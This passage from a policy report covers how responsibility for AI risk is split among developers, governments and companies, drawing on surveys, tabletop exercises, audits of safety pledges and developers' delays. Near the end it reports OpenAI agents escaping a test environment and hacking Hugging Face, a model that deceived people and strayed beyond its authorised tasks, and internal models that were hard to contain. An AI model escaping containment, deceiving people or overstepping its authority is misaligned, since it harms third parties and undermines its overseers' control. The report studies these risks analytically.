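This gap isn't a fault in itself. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines and aren't expected to. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same research team, points out that aviation, medicines and nuclear power have the same gap and manage it through compulsory standards, enforcement and liability. It describes the equivalents for AI as new or missing.

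Some panellists explained why they looked to developers first. One wrote that developers choose a model's structure and default settings, which affect everything built on it. Another disagreed in the case of discrimination, comparing a general-purpose model to a knife and arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would end up making only blunt knives. The comparison fits deliberate misuse fairly well, but it fits poorly when a hospital can't see that the model gives worse answers about some patients than about others. Another comment, also about discrimination, placed more of the burden on cloud companies, because many smaller developers just switch on the bias detection their cloud company supplies and trust it to work.

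Combining obligation, capability and influence in one score makes the results hard to apply. A rating of 5 for governments could mean that they ought to lead, that they are able to, or both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about these separately. The difference is crucial when dividing work between firms and governments, because a government may have a clear duty to deal with a risk but no staff who know how.

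*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, assigns work more practically. It sorts problems by why they remain unsolved: scientists don't yet agree on a method, established risk management doesn't fit AI, or companies aren't doing what everyone agrees they should. It then identifies the groups best placed to help in each case. A regulator can do a lot when companies neglect a known precaution, but it can't require developers to use a test that doesn't exist yet.

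The panel agreed most about who bore primary responsibility and least about ratings in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues are also inconsistent about the middle, describing users as at most moderately responsible in one place and as moderately to highly responsible in another. The ratings therefore support the claim that developers and governments bear primary responsibility better than they support any claim about how a hospital's responsibility compares with its software vendor's.

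Few panel members worked for the organisations that the panel held most responsible. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. This reduces the risk that they were protecting their employers, but it also means that few knew first-hand what a ministry or an AI laboratory can manage. About four in five came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis. A bank mainly deploys AI, so it has some interest in a finding that others should take the lead.

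MIT's summary also says experts point to the need for rules and enforcement, because voluntary action by developers isn't enough. A few panellists did write this in their comments, but the panel was asked who was responsible, not whether the law should make those parties act. Saeri and colleagues reach their conclusion by combining the ratings with the economists' argument about collective action problems, so the survey gives that argument little independent support.

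They argue that when two groups share the main responsibility, each could make up for the other's failures, but both could also fail at the same time. Strong competition gives developers a reason both to cut back on safety and to lobby for weaker rules. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much about job losses or concentration of power, and look instead to competition policy and labour protections, which only governments can provide.

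The same team plans to compare the panel's concerns with what large developers and companies say publicly about their precautions.

### What companies could do without new laws

The Delphi ratings show which groups should act but not what each should do. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, make a more specific proposal in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*. They drew on a literature review, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the frontier research and the technology moves faster than legislation.

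They describe three roles for businesses and civil society. Companies that build or use AI should manage the risks of their own systems. Large buyers, investors and insurers should reward safe developers, for example by asking about safety before signing a contract. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies should help people through the disruption, including job losses.

The duties suggested for the first role depend on the company. Frontier developers, cloud providers and deployers with high-risk uses could each keep a separate team for AI risk, set up a formal route for staff to raise concerns with senior managers, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A small deployer could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing its AI systems, roughly sorting them by risk, and giving a person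 a way to overrule the AI when the stakes are high.

A small clinic with a booking agent might do this in a few days. The manager would take charge and list the agent alongside any other AI in use. The manager might then let the agent move a routine check-up by itself but require a nurse to approve any change to a cancer scan. If the clinic also used AI to suggest diagnoses, however, it would be both small and high-risk, and the short list would look inadequate.

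Cibralic and colleagues chose actions that are feasible under existing laws and market conditions. Interviews and exercises are a reasonable way to find out whether companies could take these actions, but they can't show how much harm the actions would prevent.

In *Beyond Regulation* (2026), the Institute for Sustainable Development argues that the RAND proposal relies too heavily on deployers and voluntary action, which it compares to giving car buyers instructions for making their own seatbelts. The institute wants safeguards built into the model and wants the developer to be liable if a design flaw causes harm.

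The seatbelt comparison is only partly fair, since RAND asks more of frontier developers than of small deployers. The comparison also fits a fault in the model better than it fits a clinic's out-of-date cancellation policy. Still, Laufer and colleagues found that placing weak duties only on downstream companies can backfire, which gives the institute some support.

The complaint about voluntary action is harder to answer, because RAND says only that developers could write safety cases, and a developer that expects to lose business by being careful could decide not to. Pressure from buyers would help with some risks. If a hospital group refuses to buy an agent without a safety case, the developer has a reason to write one. But the hospital will mostly ask about dangers to its own patients and data, so its pressure won't address the externalities.

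The institute's own remedies also have problems. Liability stops working well when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. The institute also proposes that chip designers, cloud companies and leading developers form a coalition and deny computing power to any developer that rejects their safety standards. Losing computing power would be a stronger penalty than companies usually face for breaking a promise, but the coalition would still be a voluntary agreement among powerful companies, and competition law might not allow it.

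### What governments lacked in a simulated crisis

If companies can't do everything voluntarily, governments need to be able to do the rest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

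In the first part, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the danger.

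The officials also faced problems unrelated to the model. No one had agreed in advance when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies didn't know how exposed power, water and other vital systems were overall, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

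The exercises are more useful as evidence about preparation than about how likely such a crisis is, which a role-play can't show. If officials who might manage a real crisis look for an agreed threshold and can't find one, that threshold is probably missing outside the exercise too. A role-play's designers also decide much of what happens in it. The conflict of interest over FlowGPT, for example, arose because the scenario made the government a backer of the company. And about 50 officials in three countries can't represent every government. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, is similarly modest about the method, calling it a way to get structured feedback in a field of policy that is "still largely speculative".

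Together with the Delphi ratings, the European results suggest that governments have more responsibility than capability. Governments are responsible for building some of the missing capability themselves. The officials wanted independent technical staff who could evaluate models, and they saw public funding and government contracts as ways to make developers share more information. RAND's American exercises produced a longer list of needs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States should monitor the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, improve its early warning of disease outbreaks and expand its intelligence work. Developers could contribute information to these efforts but couldn't run them.

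Funding and contracts give a government less influence when the developer is foreign. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that the European Union depends too much on American frontier models and needs its own real-time monitoring and AI defences against attacks by autonomous agents. A European ministry might therefore be in a weaker position than the officials in the exercise, whose own state had funded the company they were dealing with.

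In the second part of the exercise, a competitor released a model that was just as capable but had few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The officials could no longer solve much by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. The competitor couldn't recall the copies either, so any duty on it would have had to apply before the release. The officials' remaining options were mostly to protect the systems that criminals might attack, and the proposals included simulated attacks to find weak points before criminals did.

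## Audits of company promises and disclosures

The officials in the European exercises had to rely on what a developer chose to tell them about its model. Customers, investors and many regulators are in much the same position in real life. Researchers have therefore checked the public record, either by comparing companies' promises with what they later published or by counting which risks the companies mention.

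### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
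- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

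The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, and the others included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Z.ai of China. One important commitment was to publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This commitment is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework.

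### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House promises are harder to check because much of their wording is vague. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They scored each of the 16 signatories 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

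One indicator comes from a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. Wang and colleagues gave a point if a company's documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, got the point. Both described safety checks before a model's launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0, although both surely employ people who do this work.

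The average total was 52%, Wang and colleagues report. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (The detailed results are inconsistent about Palantir, a data company, which gets full marks in one place and zero in another. With full marks for Palantir, the average would be 23%.)

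Some of these scores are too generous. A company that makes no audio or image models could get all four points for marking AI-generated content, because it had nothing to mark. Those four points out of 30 are worth 13%, the same as the total score of Apple, which does make such models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

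Other scores are probably too harsh. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The gap may be because the promises suited the forum's members better.

The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but a gap as large as the one between OpenAI and Apple is hard to explain by the scorers' judgement alone.

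The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as keeping them, differ according to what each company does, and require companies to publish evidence. The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on verification, at least in its text, because it calls for an independent auditor.

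### Report cards from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies.

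The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

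Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The table also shows which companies signed the Seoul commitments and which had published a safety framework.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes | Yes |
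| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No | No |
| xAI | F | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

Two of the seven signatories in the index, Z.ai and Mistral, had not published the framework they promised two years earlier. Publishing one didn't guarantee a good grade. xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model. A company can therefore publish a framework, the easily checked part of its Seoul promise, without limiting what it does. The reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

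Existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest area. According to the reviewers, even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling such systems, and they did better than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so a low grade partly reflects the state of the science, but it is still worrying if the companies are trying to build one anyway.

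The index is more informative about ordinary testing. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after the model had been used broadly inside the company, so any danger to or from its staff's work had gone largely unexamined in the meantime. It was the only company to explain how outside testing related to internal use, and the reviewers criticised it for what it disclosed. If disclosure usually brings criticism, other companies may disclose less.

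### How far to trust the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are deeply worried about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, warned a United Nations conference about AI just before the index came out. A panel of AI optimists might have given higher grades for the same evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven panelists disagreed.

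Two of the institute's ten indicators for information sharing measure how companies respond to the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the proposed ban on superintelligence. These are odd measures of safety, but they probably have little effect on the grades. If the reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the proposal, and the company still got a D for information sharing.

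The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more open, or the index may partly reward openness itself. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This is a fair complaint about some indicators. For example, one scores developers on whether they stop customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once customers have the weights. But releasing open weights doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

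Comparing American and Chinese companies is harder still. American developers often make public promises, while Chinese ones work under binding rules on matters such as labelling and security assessments, and tend to follow draft rules before they take effect. A Chinese company may make fewer promises because officials already tell it what to do. For this reason, the institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but those laws mostly don't cover the extreme risks the index emphasises.

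### Which risks large companies mention

The developers in the index are only a small part of the economy that AI is entering. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including banks, drug makers and retailers. Nearly all of them use AI in their work or products. The paper is a companion to the Delphi survey and uses the same list of 24 risks.

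The sample contains the 100 most valuable companies as of December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They searched the documents for 165 terms, used a language model to pick out passages that acknowledged a risk, and had a person check the result for every company and risk. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that the risk existed or was relevant, without describing any response to it.

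Even so, 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each of the 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900 nine times, because each represents nine companies. The result implies that about 65 of those 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk.

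Companies that mentioned risks mostly chose familiar ones. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Only three mentioned inequality and unemployment. None mentioned concentration of power or the dangers of a competitive race, two risks that the Delphi panel had rated among the most severe.

Overall, a risk's severity did little to predict how often companies mentioned it. Saeri and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.16 between the two, on a scale from 1 (the most severe risks are mentioned most) to −1 (the order is exactly reversed). Because there were so few risks to compare, the confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. It allows for a weak relationship in either direction but rules out a strong tendency to mention the worst risks most often.

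Companies were also no more likely to mention risks that the Delphi panel held them responsible for than other risks. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose models in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment (AI acting against people's intentions).

That last comparison probably overstates the problem. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew it. The study also left out model cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results. A developer that has caught its model deceiving testers would be more likely to disclose it there than in an annual report. The 15% may therefore be a fair measure of how many developers tell their shareholders about misalignment, but it is a poor estimate of how many take it seriously.

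Companies did respond to one factor, their own exposure. The Delphi panel had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each extra point raised the chance that a top-100 company acknowledged the risk by about 7 percentage points. This fits the theory of externalities. Companies use annual reports to tell investors what could reduce profits, and an AI system that gave a company too much power might increase them, so it would be strange for the company to list that power as a risk to shareholders.

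### Silence, inaction and safety

The main objection to all three audits is that they measure what companies say, so they can overlook risk management that a company doesn't write about and count claims that it doesn't act on.

*Unmitigated?* itself contains direct evidence for the first half of this. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some precaution against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any such risk, so at least three described precautions without naming a risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied, so documents may still be missing.

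How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on the precaution. A company has good reason not to explain how it guards its model weights, because the explanation might help a thief. The 17% average for weight security in Wang and colleagues' audit is therefore weak evidence of bad security. But a company that offers a reward for reporting flaws has to publicize it to attract reports. Half of the 16 signatories scored zero on that commitment, and for most of them the simplest explanation is that they offered no such reward for their AI systems.

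The second half of the objection is more serious for anyone who wants to rely on disclosure. A legal department could write a paragraph acknowledging all 24 risks in an afternoon, and the company would then look better than any other in the study without having changed its AI systems. Naming a risk does at least give outsiders something to ask about, but companies currently rarely say which precaution addresses which risk, so outsiders can't judge whether the precaution is enough.

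A hospital choosing between two AI agents would also have trouble comparing the vendors by their disclosures. If only one vendor's documents mention misread instructions, that vendor may be more careful, or its lawyers may simply have written more thorough documents. The hospital would learn more by asking both vendors for their test results.

### What happened when climate reporting became compulsory

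Saeri and colleagues reply that disclosure can change behaviour once the law requires it, citing climate reporting as an example. In 2013 the United Kingdom began to require listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, though the rule didn't require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with listed companies elsewhere in Europe, without a significant change in their gross profit margins.

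The comparison with other European companies is meant to remove changes that would have happened without the British law. For example, if cheaper clean energy cut emissions by 5% at the other companies, and emissions fell by 13% at the British ones, the method would attribute the difference of about 8 percentage points to the law.

The law revealed little new information. Power stations and large factories were already reporting their emissions to a public European register, and anyone willing to do the work could have added up the figures for each owner. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also taken part in a voluntary reporting scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the law worked as a "pillory" because it put a single total for the whole company where investors, customers and staff would see it. If they are right, the legal requirement had an effect that years of voluntary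 reporting had not.

The studies found that emissions fell, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put it at 14% to 18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put it at about 16%. The same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have contributed to the fall. Some companies may also have moved emissions to sites outside Europe, which the register doesn't cover.

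The result may not carry over to AI. Emissions are measured in tonnes, and the European register had fixed rules for calculating them and used accredited outsiders to verify the figures. To report lower emissions, a company mostly had to burn less fuel or buy its power from someone else. AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement. If a law made companies list their AI risks, the easiest way to comply would be to list more risks, not to reduce them.

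The G7's Hiroshima framework, a voluntary questionnaire that began in 2025, is the closest thing AI has to a common reporting format. In the first round, 24 organisations reported, and reviewers found the answers hard to compare or verify. A new version in May 2026 has more structured questions, but companies can still complete it without matching their precautions to their risks. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, plus further risks based on their sector and role in AI, and name the precaution for each.

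That would make the reports easier to compare, but the climate result suggests that reporting something countable matters more. Mining disclosures may be a better model than carbon disclosures. Downar and colleagues cite research on an American law that required mining companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, after which worker safety improved. An AI developer could similarly publish how many serious incidents it had, or how many models its staff used widely before outsiders had finished testing them. However, a mining company can't easily overlook an injured miner, while a developer could lower its count of AI incidents by monitoring its models less closely. Someone outside the company would therefore need to check how thoroughly it had monitored them.

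## How AI developers have acted when safety conflicted with competition

Audits can show whether a company has published what it promised, but they are less useful for finding out whether it would keep a promise if doing so let a rival get ahead. A few cases from 2023 to 2026 provide some evidence on the second question. Nearly all involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

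### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from a frontier developer. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause development and deployment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

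The pledge always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic might weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones, and it would then try hard to persuade the US government to act. Many people still took the pledge to pause as a firm commitment, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for failing to correct them.

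Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and to apply stricter safeguards from May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But by its own account, Anthropic was able to put these safeguards in place, so it didn't have to choose whether to stop work while its rivals carried on. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, before it had faced that choice.

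### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of precautions for four dangerous capabilities. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low.

For a model that could help a team of experts create a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of use and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends an industry-wide standard under which a developer would make a strong argument that its model won't make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely. That would probably require enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. Anthropic hopes to meet this standard but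 won't promise to do so alone.

The new policy does add some duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge in it when the absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

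An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, they apply as follows:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
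- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Roughly, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress.

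None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it rewrote the policy to address. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. If every developer adopted the second promise, they could all be careful because each would see the others being careful. They could also all be careless without breaking the promise, because none would have evidence that the others were safe.

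Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't keep up. Now it plans for weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time, because it now keeps the weaker plan in that case instead of the stronger one.

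### Whether dropping the pledge was reasonable

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If it stopped while others continued with weaker protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A pause based on such evidence would have been hard to defend to investors and unlikely to persuade rivals or governments. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave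 Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Developers also faced a technical obstacle. RAND says its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet. A developer that promised to meet it soon would have been committing to a long pause.

The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but every developer can believe that it is more careful than the others, which would give them all a reason to continue. Dropping the pledge also gave up a useful warning, because losing money by stopping is stronger evidence that a company believes its own warnings than publishing a worrying report and launching anyway.

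Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, particularly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent. The loss of the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think an honest, weaker policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. In the spring, they also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. That criticism has less force now because Anthropic has supported compulsory testing since June.

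### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI had a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

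In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

A second problem emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This time the framework required the company to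 slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a developer gave up for safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

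OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which hadn't covered every training run in which a model could use tools. If the new system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure.

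Meta was speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, at least according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Neither of OpenAI's August statements used the exception for careless rivals, but the delay to its products seems to have been short. Going by the dates in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came out in the first days of September, less than a month after the warning about its hacking ability.

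OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more than its predecessor did and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about two months later. That release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the faults in GPT-6.1. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

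Shelving GPT-6.1 is also weaker evidence of public spirit than it may seem, because the model's faults would have driven customers away. A hospital, for example, wouldn't want an agent that deceives its staff or changes records without permission. The August slowdown is a better test, because most victims of a hacking model would be people who weren't OpenAI's customers. But another breach could also have led to lawsuits and damaged the company's reputation.

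### Anthropic's own delays

Around the time it dropped its pledge, Anthropic began holding back Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software. Amodei later wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic appears to have given up more of its competitive advantage here than in any other known act of restraint. Yet its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the February version removed earlier references to them. A company may therefore do more or less than its written policy requires.

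The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November was different because no particular incident caused it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security and safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

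Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, as a business risk. The blog accepts that a real delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic's products went on sale as usual that autumn, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

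A rough calculation shows how far these delays could set a developer back against its rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites research by the evaluation organisation METR which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If a developer stood completely still, a rival improving at that rate would gain about 8% on it in task length after two weeks, 27% after six weeks and 100% after four months. The true losses were surely smaller, because neither company stopped all its research and Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally.

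### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

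OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic's first point is right. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the agents did their damage during a test. A company that only delays selling a model can therefore leave much of the danger in place, and may add to it by using the model to build a stronger one.

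"Many employees" could mean dozens or thousands, so the report is poor evidence of how common the fear is. It is better evidence that people with direct knowledge disagree about whether their employers are being careful enough. Outsiders who see only the published reports would have had trouble discovering this disagreement.

### A small and selective record

Together, these cases show that a leading developer can slow down before a law or an agreement stops its rivals too, contrary to the most pessimistic view of voluntary action. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic gave up part of a lead. The cases don't show how often companies act this way. Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety and to keep quiet about launching one despite doubts, so the public record probably overrepresents restraint.

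It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. A training run can start late because the chips or the data aren't ready, and the company may describe the delay as a safety measure. The evidence is better for the Hugging Face case than for the rest because METR investigated the breach from outside, but an investigation of a breach doesn't measure the losses from the later pause.

The longest delay in these cases was about four months. Both companies were at or near the front of the field and had plenty of money, which makes waiting easier. A developer that was running out of money or expected to lose its position permanently might behave differently. None of the cases shows what a company would do if making a model safe took two years.

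### Calls to slow down together

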